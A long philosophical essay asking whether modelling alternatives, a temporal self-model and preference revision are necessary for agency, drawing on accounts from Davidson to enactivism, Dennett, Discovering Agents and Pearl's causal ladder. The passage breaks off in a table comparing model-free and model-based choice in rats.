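# Which cognitive capacities are necessary for agency: modelling alternatives, modelling oneself over time, and revising one's preferences

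## What is agency, and what would make a capacity necessary for it?

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is anything that has it. Agency is studied mainly in the philosophy of action, though biologists, psychologists and computer scientists also use the word for the organisms and machines they study. There is no generally accepted definition. Ferrero's (2022) introduction to *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* doesn't offer one, and starts from the everyday contrast between what merely happens, such as a nosebleed, and what someone or something does, such as getting up after a fall. Much of the disagreement is about how much cognition acting requires. Three common candidates are representing alternative futures, keeping a model of oneself over time, and evaluating and revising one's own preferences.

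A bacterium swims towards sugar. A rat runs down the arm of a maze where it found food the day before. A man called Larry walks to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. An engineer tells a coding assistant to repair a program, and it edits the files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass. All four pursue goals in roughly Ferrero's sense, in that they behave in ways that bring them closer to a goal and compensate when something gets in the way. That description is too loose, since a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a knock. Ferrero suggests that a good account should exclude physical systems that simply settle into equilibrium, but leaves open whether outward behaviour is enough to distinguish these systems from ones that pursue goals, or whether pursuing a goal requires an inner representation of it. Larry is an agent on every view short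 of outright scepticism about agency, but whether the other three are agents is disputed.

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Joined to software that gives it memory, tools and repeated steps towards a task, it becomes a language-model agent, such as the coding assistant. Developers often train such systems further by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts its behaviour towards actions that earn more reward. This training produces a policy, a rule that takes the system's situation and outputs an action or a probability for each action. A policy need not represent the future. For example, "at the junction, turn left" is a policy that a rat could follow.

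### The standard conception and the causal theory

Philosophers usually begin with people like Larry and explain their actions through mental states. A belief represents how things are, such as that Gus cuts hair. A desire represents how Larry would like things to be, such as his hair being shorter. An intention settles what he is going to do. Someone can want clean teeth, believe that only a dentist can clean them, and still stay at home for months before forming the intention to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* uses a case like this to explain why Michael Bratman, whose work centres on planning, refused to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs. Most philosophers of action now agree with him.

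The standard conception of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls it, goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963. Its first claim is that action depends on intentional action. If someone turns on a light and accidentally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something the person did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". The second claim is that acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarises Anscombe as holding that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reasons. Larry can answer that question about his walk but not about his nosebleed. On this conception, a being has agency if and only if it can act intentionally.

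The standard conception leaves open what it is to act for a reason. Davidson argued that the reason must cause the action. Suppose that Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Two pairs of belief and desire would then each make sense of his walk, but he went for the haircut. According to Davidson, the pair that explains the walk, the "primary reason", is the one that caused it. His opponents need another way to distinguish the two pairs. Some appeal to what the person would have done in other circumstances (would Larry have gone if Gus had stopped cutting hair?) and deny that the answer depends on inner causes. Most of the field sided with Davidson, and the causal theory of action, in its usual form, holds that a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way.

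The phrase "in the right way" has proved hard to define. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His belief and desire have caused the very movement that would satisfy the desire, but he has not let go intentionally. Some proposed repairs require the movement to stay responsive to information while it is happening. A climber who was letting go intentionally would change his grip if he discovered that the rope was sticky, or that a latch held it to his hips. Davidson doubted that any such repair could give a full analysis.

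The causal theory makes little use of the three candidate capacities. It requires a belief, a desire, usually an intention, and a proper causal link to the action, but no model of oneself or assessment of one's desires. The only foresight it requires is the belief that the action would bring about the end, and an agent can have that belief without comparing that future with any other.

Even so, a bacterium does not meet the theory's requirements, and philosophers disagree about whether a rat does. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires in the relevant sense. Others ascribe them to an animal wherever that best explains its behaviour, but the best explanation is often hard to identify. Kim Sterelny has argued that an explanation can sometimes replace a desire, without loss, with a drive, a simpler mechanism that represents nothing. Philosophers disagree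 about the coding assistant for a different reason. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, separates instrumentalist approaches, which treat having representations as a matter of showing a certain pattern of behaviour, from approaches that look for real internal representations. On Daniel Dennett's instrumentalist view, anything we can usefully and extensively predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it is an intentional system, and the assistant has no special difficulty in qualifying. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects many readers to object that this makes agency depend on the observer. For a realist, good predictions don't settle whether the assistant has beliefs and desires, because that also depends on what goes on inside it.

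### Three levels of agency

The bacterium can be read as refuting the standard theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead favours treating the theory as an account of one central kind of agency and allowing simpler kinds beside it. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that philosophers find it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms because they usually take human intentional action as their model.

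Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, argued in *Agency and Moral Status* (2017) that human and nonhuman animals call for more than one conception of agency. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that he distinguished three levels at a symposium of the Canadian research consortium IVADO in May 2026. Minimal agency is goal-directed, self-regulated interaction with an environment, and does not require beliefs or desires. Intentional agency adds acting on states that represent how things are and how the agent wants them to be. Rational agency adds the capacity to assess and revise one's beliefs and desires in the light of reasons. Sebo advised asking which capacities matter for the question at hand, rather than whether artificial systems are "really" agents.

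Larry has agency at all three levels. The rat has minimal agency and, if explaining its behaviour requires desires and not only drives, intentional agency as well. The bacterium has only minimal agency. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, attribute agency about as widely. They hold that a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to anchor, has some claim to agency, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the plan of a room. Enactive theories, which tie agency to the way living things maintain themselves, would count the larva as an agent but not the vacuum cleaner.

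The coding assistant is a hard case because people disagree about what it lacks. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems have no genuine agency, partly because they operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. Chai and Railton agree that people mostly supply the goals and that the systems' freedom is mostly limited to sub-goals and plans, but they treat this as a fact about present systems, not a bar to agency. Sebo adds that critics should not hold AI to a stricter standard than humans, whose goals also owe a good deal to biology and upbringing. His point counts against the view that an outside origin by itself disqualifies a goal, but it counts less against the objection that the system cannot change a goal once it has one, which concerns preference revision.

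In Sebo's scheme, each level keeps what the levels below it have and adds something. Ferrero points out that this is a substantive assumption. On a rival view, rationality transforms the capacities it joins, so a desire that its owner can question is a different sort of state from one that its owner cannot. If that view is right, evidence about how rats pursue food is less informative about how Larry does. Sebo's assumption makes it easier to compare very different systems, which is a reason to adopt it provisionally but not evidence that it is true.

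### What each capacity could mean

Each candidate capacity has weaker and stronger readings, and the arguments for a weak reading often do nothing for a strong one.

On its weak reading, modelling alternatives means representing two or more courses of action that are still open, and what each would lead to. A rat does this if, at a junction, it anticipates food on the left and nothing on the right. On the strong reading, it means full counterfactual modelling, which also covers what would have happened had the past gone differently. Larry, sitting in the queue, does this when he thinks that if he had booked, he would be in the chair by now. He has to hold most of the actual past fixed while changing one part of it, which predicting the future does not require. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) places model-based deliberation among the hallmarks of genuine agency, well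 above thermostats and bare self-maintenance. Something can have alternatives without representing them, as a coin-operated machine does when it could dispense either of two drinks. When List makes "alternative possibilities" a condition of free will, he means that the agent could take different courses, not that it represents them.

A self-model is a system's representation of itself: its body, abilities, states or dispositions. The least demanding related capacity is telling self from environment, which an animal does when it turns its head and does not react as though the room had moved. A temporal self-model is much more demanding, because it represents the system as the same one in its past and future, so that a promise it made yesterday and a toothache it will have tomorrow are both its own. The self-monitoring that Chai and Railton pair with planning falls between the two, and keeps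 a sequence of actions on course. A coding assistant that consults a log of earlier steps has a record of what happened, but this alone does not establish whether it represents those steps as its own.

Preference revision can mean three things, from weakest to strongest. In the weakest sense, an agent changes only its means. If Gus is shut, Larry looks for another barber, but what he wants hasn't changed. In the second sense, an agent evaluates its desires by asking whether it has good reason for them, as Larry might ask why he cares so much about impressing people he dislikes. Harry Frankfurt's influential account of persons is based on something close to this. In the strongest sense, an agent must also be able to change its final preferences, which are preferences for things for their own sake. Evaluation and change can each happen without the other. A smoker may condemn the craving for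 years and still have it, while illness, age or, in an artificial system, retraining can change what an agent ultimately wants without the agent assessing it. A change is revision in the sense that matters for rational agency only if it results from the agent's own assessment.

### Kinds of necessity

The word "necessary" is also ambiguous. In chess, following the rules is constitutively necessary for playing, because someone who moves the pieces wherever they like is not playing chess at all. Looking several moves ahead is not necessary in this sense, since a beginner who never does it is still playing. But if no one can beat a master without looking ahead, then it is functionally necessary for playing at that standard. A good night's sleep is merely useful, because it raises the odds of winning but people can win without it.

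A capacity is constitutively necessary for agency if, by the nature of agency, nothing that lacks it can be an agent. It is functionally necessary if a system cannot reach a certain level of performance without it. A claim of functional necessity is incomplete until it specifies the performance and the conditions, including how much time, memory and experience the system has. Chai and Railton observe that wired-in behaviour takes little cognition and works well in recurring circumstances, but leaves an agent less flexible when circumstances change. This is a good argument that richer capacities are useful. Showing that they are functionally necessary would also require a specified degree of change and a reason to think that nothing simpler could cope with it.

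Causal necessity is also easily mistaken for constitutive necessity. Some feminist philosophers argue that a person's relationships with others are essential to being autonomous. Andrea Westlund replies, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that most traditional theories can accept this if relationships are causally necessary, meaning that they develop and sustain an autonomous person. Those theories have to change only if relationships are part of what autonomy is. Similarly, a child may need some form of self-model to become an agent of a certain kind without the model being part of what that agency consists in.

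Seven readings (two for alternatives, two for the self, three for preferences) and three levels of agency give twenty-one possible claims of constitutive necessity, not counting claims about performance. Some are trivial. Rational agency by definition includes the capacity to assess and revise one's desires, so evaluating desires is necessary for it. Two substantive questions are whether that capacity must extend to final preferences and whether either lower level of agency requires any such capacity.

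### How to test a claim of necessity

Philosophers usually test such claims with counterexamples, which are real or imagined cases of agency without the capacity. One sound case is enough to refute a constitutive claim, but a defender can deny either that the case involves agency or that the capacity is missing. List makes the second reply in the parallel debate about free will. When the authorities asked Martin Luther to renounce his criticism of the Church, he supposedly said that he could do no other. Dennett counts this as a free choice without alternatives, and so as a counterexample to the view that freedom requires them. List answers that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. The disagreement is therefore about what "could" means, and intuitions about Luther will not settle it. A defender who instead denies that there is agency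 in every awkward case is stipulating what the word "agency" means rather than discovering something about agency.

Researchers look for empirical counterexamples in dissociations, where a person, an animal or a machine has one capacity but lacks another. If a patient has lost capacity C and still does A, then doing A does not require C, at least at that time. Such results are rarely clear-cut. The loss may be partial, or the test for C may really measure speech or attention. C may also be more easily damaged than A, which is why neuropsychologists value a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern. Most patients also had C earlier in life, so their cases cannot rule out that C was needed to learn A. An animal that does A without ever having had C would rule this out, but it is harder to prove that an animal lacks a capacity than that it has one. In artificial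 systems, an experimenter can delete a component and see what fails.

Functional claims can sometimes be tested in a third way, by proof. Imagine a machine that sees a light, red or green with equal probability. After the light goes out, the machine must turn left if it was red and right if it was green. If nothing in the machine differs according to the colour it saw, it turns left with the same probability *p* in both cases. It is then correct with probability *p* after red and 1 − *p* after green, so its overall success rate is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½. Any machine that beats chance must therefore carry some internal trace of the colour. This is as strong as a claim of functional necessity can be, but it depends on the proof's assumptions. A machine that dropped a marker on the floor and read it later would need no internal trace, so the proof has to assume that the surroundings preserve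 none. The proof also doesn't settle the constitutive question, since a machine that scores ½ has failed at the task but may still be an agent.

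## Can something be an agent without any of the three capacities?

The usual example of an agent with none of the three capacities is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The example works only if the bacterium lacks all three and is still an agent. It fairly clearly lacks them. While the concentration of sugar is rising, *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, tends to keep swimming in the same direction. When the concentration falls, it is quicker to tumble and set off in a random new direction. On average this carries it up the gradient. As Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* (2009), its surroundings affect it only as a single quantity that goes up or down, so it cannot tell that it is moving through space. It needs a brief trace of the recent concentration, but it does not represent where another direction would lead, or itself as the thing that is moving,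 and it cannot assess whether sugar is worth pursuing.

Whether the bacterium is an agent is harder to settle. On some accounts, the answer depends on how the organism works, and on others, on what best explains its behaviour.

### Systems that maintain themselves

Barandiaran and his co-authors belong to the enactive tradition, which ties agency to self-maintenance. They start by describing an agent, in terms they hope nobody will dispute, as a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They draw three conditions from this description, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

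Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A gas in a bottle doesn't, because the bottle holds it together. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. The argument for requiring individuality in this sense is that an observer who draws a line around a system must already be an individual, and if that depended on a second observer, the explanation would never end. This shows that some individuals must define themselves, but not that every agent must, since a robot might have a boundary only because we group its parts together and still act.

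Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. This is hard to pin down because physical influence runs both ways between a system and its environment. One proposal is that an agent supplies the energy for its actions. That works for a cell that pumps ions against a gradient, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings, and gliding still seems to be something the bird does. A statistical proposal is that changes in an agent should reliably come before changes in its environment. But diving off a cliff and falling off it involve almost the same motions, because gravity and air resistance dominate both descents after the first split second.

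Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for something weaker than causing the whole interaction. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of the environment and *Q* the set of conditions under which they interact. Two equations describe how each changes:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

So far, the two sides are on a par. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* is some of the conditions in *Q* and *T* is a limited stretch of time. During that time, the system's own state changes the conditions of the interaction. The diver's muscles do this when they take her from solid ground into free fall, and the bird does it by adjusting its wings. Neither has to do it continuously. The authors concede that modellers can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or an ordinary variable, so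 the distinction is less objective than they would like.

The argument for requiring normativity uses the example of a tremor in a person with Parkinson's disease. The person is an individual and her body produces the movement, yet we don't regard the tremor as an action because there is no norm that it could meet or fail to meet. An agent can fail in this way, unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The norm must be the system's own, not a standard that an observer applies from outside.

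The authors apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming up a gradient, driven by its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

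They take the three conditions to be sufficient as well as necessary because they find it very hard to conceive of something that meets all three and is not an agent. This is an appeal to intuition, and anyone who reserves the word "agent" for beings with beliefs can reject it.

Their better argument is that the conditions have a common origin, which a protocell illustrates. In this very simple cell-like system, a network of chemical reactions produces and repairs its own components, including the membrane around them. By rebuilding its membrane, the protocell distinguishes itself from its surroundings, which gives it individuality. It would fall apart if the reactions stopped, so some circumstances are good or bad for it regardless of what an observer thinks, which gives it norms. Sooner or later it also has to regulate its exchanges with the outside, for example by pumping ions across the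 membrane, which gives it interactional asymmetry.

The final definition generalises from this case. An agent is "an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment" and helps sustain itself by doing so. "Autonomous" means the system is a network in which every process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so any process would run down in isolation. "Adaptively" means the system's changes to this coupling help maintain some of those processes. This definition is narrower than Sebo's definition of minimal agency, which does not include self-maintenance.

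None of the three capacities appears in the definition. Individuality is easiest to confuse with modelling oneself, but a protocell can build a membrane without representing itself. Its norms are conditions for its survival, not desires it could examine.

If the definition requires every change to help maintain the system, then a bacterium that swims into a poison has not acted at all, even badly. But the definition is clearly meant to allow agents to fail, so it is better to read it as requiring only that the mechanism usually helps maintain the system.

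A common objection is that this account is too biological. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it to require metabolic self-maintenance, and concludes that on this view artificial systems do not have even minimal agency. But Barandiaran and his co-authors say that life is sufficient for agency, not necessary. The interdependent processes could be patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices, and the norm could be to keep a habit going. They do rule out systems that only satisfy a norm imposed from outside, such as a program that optimises a function its designer has fixed. So the definition does not exclude machines in principle. The objection is stronger against the link to self-maintenance. Larry's haircut does little to keep him in existence, and the suggestion that it sustains some pattern of habit is still mostly undeveloped, since Barandiaran and his co-authors describe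 this line of research as almost unexplored.

### Burge's primitive agency

The philosopher Tyler Burge also finds agency in very simple organisms, but he doesn't tie it to self-maintenance. In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), he describes primitive agency as coordinated, functional behaviour by a whole organism, as opposed to a process in one of its parts. A paramecium, a single-celled creature covered in tiny hairs, acts when it swims by beating those hairs in a coordinated way. Digestion also serves an organism, but it doesn't count as agency because a subsystem carries it out.

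Burge thinks representation begins with perception, which requires constancies, such as the ability to recognise the same size or shape when the stimulation reaching the senses changes. A paramecium responds to stimulation but has no constancies, so it acts without representing anything. It can still do well or badly, because feeding and escaping have standards of success that apply even if the organism can't represent those standards.

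Burge and the enactivists would agree about most of the cases in the table. Both have reason to exclude the tremor and passive osmosis, and both can admit the gliding bird. They differ over what kind of thing can act. Burge's candidates are whole organisms, while the enactive definition admits any self-sustaining network as a candidate, which could include an immune system or a set of habits inside a person. They also differ over behaviour that doesn't benefit the animal. For example, a Pacific salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies. Burge's account easily covers this because the whole fish is behaving in a coordinated way with an obvious function. An enactivist has to find something in the salmon that the journey helps to maintain. Burge's account fits ordinary judgements better here, though he says less about why the standards of success belong to the organism.

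Some enactivists extend the argument to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses their examples, which include driving a familiar car and improvising jazz, where a skilled person responds directly to the situation without deliberating. These enactivists argue that explaining each adjustment by a separate mental representation would be clumsy and would require too much processing. Defenders of the standard theory reply that a belief or intention can guide an action without conscious thought, and that skilled performances usually serve longer-term goals, such as reaching the driver's destination. The reply is convincing for most human examples, but it doesn't work for the paramecium, which has no longer-term goals.

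### The intentional stance and the thermostat

Dennett is willing to ascribe beliefs and desires to anything when doing so predicts its behaviour well, and he bases this view on a distinction between three styles of explanation. We take the physical stance when we predict a thing's behaviour from its physical properties, and the design stance when we predict it from what the thing is built to do. We take the intentional stance when we ascribe beliefs and desires to the thing and predict that it will do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

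The intentional stance therefore does not require any particular internal mechanism. On this view, a system can have intentional agency without any internal process that compares possible futures, represents the system to itself or examines its desires.

The usual objection is that if good prediction is enough for agency, a thermostat is an agent. We can predict what it does by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder than that. Many people take this to refute the account. A follower of Dennett can answer that attributing beliefs and desires must improve on the predictions we could make without them. From the design stance, we can already predict that the thermostat will switch on the heating below 20 degrees, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds almost nothing. It adds much more for an animal that can reach food by many routes. This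 position is coherent, but it makes agency a matter of degree, with thermostats at or just below the bottom of the scale and no sharp boundary between agents and other things.

However, someone who thinks it absurd to count thermostats as agents can still hold that bacteria are agents without the three capacities. The enactive definition excludes thermostats because a thermostat does not produce or repair itself, its owner chooses the temperature, and a cold room does it no harm.

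### Acting differently if the effects were different

Another problem with judging agency by a system's actual behaviour is that accidents can seem purposeful. A rock of exactly the right size may block a pipe as well as if someone had chosen it for the purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) excludes such accidents by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

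Their simplest example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that *q* falls to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start to choose left. The same happens if *q* stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so bad that *p* falls to 0.25. If both change at once, right is again the better choice.

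The method can also distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. This identifies something like a final preference from behaviour alone, without assuming that the mouse has ever reflected on it. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies who is deciding and for what, but the proof assumes, among other things, that agents always choose the option with the highest expected payoff and break ties consistently, which real mice do only roughly.

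The definition contains a counterfactual, but it doesn't require the agent to model one. The experimenter considers what would happen if the cheese were elsewhere. The mouse only has to change its behaviour when the cheese moves, and according to the paper it could come to do so through repeated trials. A very simple learner could do this by storing one number for each direction, recording how often that direction had recently led to cheese, and usually choosing the direction with the higher number while occasionally trying the other. After the cheese moved, the number for "right" would fall towards 0.3, the number for "left" would rise towards 0.7, and the learner would switch. It would never represent the cheese as having moved, or what would have happened had it gone the other way. Something can be sensitive to changed conditions without representing them, just as salt would dissolve if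 someone put it in water but contains no representation of water.

This account is stricter about thermostats than Dennett's. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat does not count as an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. On this account, the same is true of most policies trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and no longer adapts, so the agent is the training process as a whole.

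The bacterium meets this standard less clearly than the simple learner does. If the effect of its flagella were reversed, an individual bacterium would probably keep responding in the old way and drift away from the sugar, while natural selection might correct the fault over many generations. In that case the lineage adapts, not the cell. A bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism might adapt to a different change, by no longer pursuing a chemical that had stopped feeding it. *Discovering Agents* therefore supports the claim that agency does not need the three capacities, since the simple learner passes, but it gives only qualified support to the bacterium as the favourite example.

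### Is agency relative to a frame?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) suggests that whether the bacterium or the thermostat is an agent has no answer until someone chooses a frame of reference, so the disagreement over them need not mean that one account is wrong. The paper adopts the enactive conditions, splits normativity into having a goal and adapting in pursuit of it, and argues that each of the resulting four conditions depends on a prior choice.

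The first choice is where to draw the boundary. A person who feels their way with a stick can be treated as one system with the stick or as a separate system that uses it. The second is which causal variables to include. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds agents only relative to a set of variables. The third is what makes a goal meaningful. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if it aimed to roll downhill. Reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of this problem. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, every behaviour is optimal and so fits that "goal". Some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, has to exclude such cases. The last choice is what counts as adapting. A fixed policy seems to adapt if adapting means giving different outputs for different inputs,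 but not if it means changing the output for the same input.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument, not a proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. They do call the choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that several boundaries are possible, not that all are equally good. On the enactive definition, one boundary is preferable because the processes inside it keep one another going, and the frame-dependence argument does not explain why that reason fails. The argument is stronger for interactional asymmetry, where the enactivists themselves admit that the modeller has a choice.

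A property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are objective facts. So frame-dependence doesn't by itself support the objection in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) that it makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The objection is fairer to *Agency in Physics* (2020), which treats agency as a way of describing events that ignores some of the physical links behind them. When physicists write that an agent compresses a gas, the agent may be a person with a piston or the wind pushing air down a mountainside. An "agent" in this sense needs none of the three capacities, but it doesn't need a goal either, so this sense tells us little about bacteria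 or people.

If frame-dependence is right, it undermines any unqualified claim that a capacity is constitutively necessary for agency. The bacterium would not count as an agent in a frame where only represented goals are meaningful, but someone could choose another frame in which it does. Anyone who claims that a capacity is necessary would then have to argue for the frame as well as for the capacity.

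### Does even the minimum require modelling or learning?

Two further accounts seem to set a higher minimum. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) defines an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. If this is correct, the bacterium is an agent only if it models something, and the first of the three capacities, modelling alternatives, may seem necessary after all.

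But Barzegar and colleagues use "modelling" in a very weak sense. A system only has to sort incoming data into categories, provided that the result affects what it does next. They accept that even a single electron could in principle qualify, by categorising its interactions according to its position and spin, although they grant that this is counterintuitive. The bacterium easily meets this standard, since it responds differently to rising and falling concentrations. Simulating situations that have not occurred comes in only at the higher levels of their scale, after feedback among a system's models and the use of stored patterns. Their requirement is therefore compatible with everything said so far about bacteria, and it does not support the claim that every agent represents the alternative futures its actions could lead to.

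Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that an agent must control what it does, that control requires the mechanism behind the behaviour to be the agent's own, and that a system makes a mechanism its own by learning. He tests the idea on an artificial system, the Projective Simulation model. In its basic form, the model plays a game in which an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the model must block it by moving to the same side. At first it chooses at random. Each time a move succeeds, the model becomes more likely to repeat it when shown the same arrow, until it blocks the attacker most of the time.

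Räz compares the learning model with one that its designers have wired to give the correct answers from the start. The wired model plays perfectly, but he denies that it is an agent, because everything it does was up to the designers. When the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds, the success rate of one version of the learning model drops from over 90 per cent to under 10 per cent, then recovers with further training. The wired model's success rate drops from 100 per cent to zero and stays there.

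Even if Räz is right about learning, it is not one of the three capacities. The basic model consists of two possible inputs, two possible outputs and the strengths of the connections between them. It has no representation of reasons or intentions, no model of itself and no influence over what counts as a reward. By his standard, it still has a rudimentary form of agency once it has learned.

There are also reasons to doubt that learning is necessary. Räz considers an improved wired model that repeats a response if it earned a reward and switches if it didn't. This model can handle the reversed arrows, but he excludes it because its designers decided in advance how it would respond to every history. Yet he acknowledges that the learning model's designers also chose its learning rule. Apart from chance, that rule determines how the model responds to every history too, so the two models seem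 to differ only in degree. His argument is also most persuasive when there is a designer who could own the mechanism instead. Nobody designed the bacterium, and it builds and repairs the machinery that moves it. This arguably gives it a better claim to ownership than adjusting a few connection strengths would. A newly hatched turtle crawls to the sea without having learned to, and it would be odd to deny that the crawl is something it does.

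Räz's second argument concerns performance. In his example, a model must find a target on a grid with walls. A model that stored a route for every possible arrangement would soon run out of memory, because a grid of only 36 squares, each either open or blocked, has nearly 69 billion arrangements. A learning version of Projective Simulation cuts its average journey from several hundred steps to about 15. This is a claim of functional necessity, and it holds only against a model that stores every route. A fixed rule, such as always following the wall on one side, would get a model through many mazes with hardly any memory and no learning, though seldom by the shortest route.

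## Does pursuing a goal require representing alternative futures?

A bacterium swims towards sugar without representing where any other course would take it. Some philosophers nevertheless think that an agent must be able to imagine alternatives. Moruzzi (2022), in *Climbing the Ladder*, argues that we should attribute agency to a system only if it can reason counterfactually. Her main reason is that an agent has to cope with new situations, and knowing past correlations is not enough for that. Her example is Bob, who wants to lose weight. He notices that playing basketball is correlated with losing weight, joins a team to test whether playing causes the loss, and then works out that cycling, which he hasn't tried, should help for the same reason.

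Hills (2019), in *Neurocognitive free will*, sets a similar requirement, but for free will. Many organisms, including bacteria, can vary what they do in the same circumstances. Hills argues that free will also requires deliberation, in which a mind searches its own representations for possible courses of action. Someone can accept this and still hold that creatures can act without free will. Moruzzi's claim is stronger, because it implies that anything that cannot imagine alternatives has no agency.

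### Predicting and looking back

Moruzzi takes her idea of counterfactual reasoning from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranges questions about cause and effect on a ladder with three rungs:

- Association: P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of *y* given that we observe *x*.
- Intervention: P(*y* | do(*x*)) is the probability of *y* if we make *x* happen.
- Counterfactuals: P(*y*′<sub>*x*′</sub> | *x*, *y*) is the probability that *y*′ would have happened if *x*′ had happened, given that we in fact observed *x* and *y*.

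The first two can differ. Suppose a lever in a rat's cage drops by itself whenever a feeder is about to release food. A rat that watches the lever will see that food nearly always follows when it is down, so P(food | lever down) is high. But the lever doesn't trigger the feeder. If the rat pushes it down, food is no more likely than at any other moment, so P(food | do(lever down)) may be very low. An animal deciding whether to push the lever needs P(food | do(lever down)).

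Counterfactual questions require still more knowledge. Take two machines that each let a rat use only the lever or the chain on each trial. In the first, a hidden coin toss before each trial connects the feeder to either the lever or the chain. In the second, the toss determines whether there is any food, which either the lever or the chain can release. In both machines, each option produces food half the time. Suppose the rat presses the lever and gets nothing. Pulling the chain instead would certainly have produced food in the first machine and could not have in the second. A rat could know how often every possible intervention produces food and still not know what would have happened. It doesn't need to know this to choose its next action, because the next trial starts with a new toss and the two options are again equally good.

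Choosing between options by their likely results therefore requires answers about interventions, not about what would have happened. This weakens Moruzzi's argument. She treats Bob's question about whether he would lose weight if he cycled as counterfactual, but it is about an intervention, because he has yet to try cycling. He reaches the third rung, counterfactuals, only when he asks whether he would have stayed slimmer if he had eaten less on holiday in Italy. The answer might help him find the cause of his weight gain and plan better, but that doesn't make looking back necessary for agency.

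Some animals may represent alternatives they have passed up. Steiner and Redish (2014) let rats choose between waiting for food at one feeding site and moving on to the next. When a rat had skipped a short wait and then met a long one, it tended to look back towards the site it had passed, and cells in two regions of its brain represented the action it had missed. This is some evidence of regret, but the rats' search for food didn't depend on regret, since they were already searching before they had anything to regret.

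### Stored values and predictions

An animal may not even need to predict the results of its options to choose between them. Researchers in reinforcement learning distinguish model-free from model-based control. In model-free control, a system chooses using stored values that summarise how much reward each action has brought in the past. In model-based control, it predicts the outcome of an action and evaluates that outcome at the time of choice.

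A rat has learned that pressing a lever brings sucrose and pulling a chain brings food pellets. It prefers sucrose, so from experience it has stored a value of 0.8 for the lever and 0.5 for the chain. Then, away from the lever, it drinks sucrose, falls ill and no longer wants any.

| Action | Outcome | Stored value of the action | Present value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the lever | Sucrose | 0.8 | 0 |
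| Pull the chain | Pellets | 0.5 | 0.5 |

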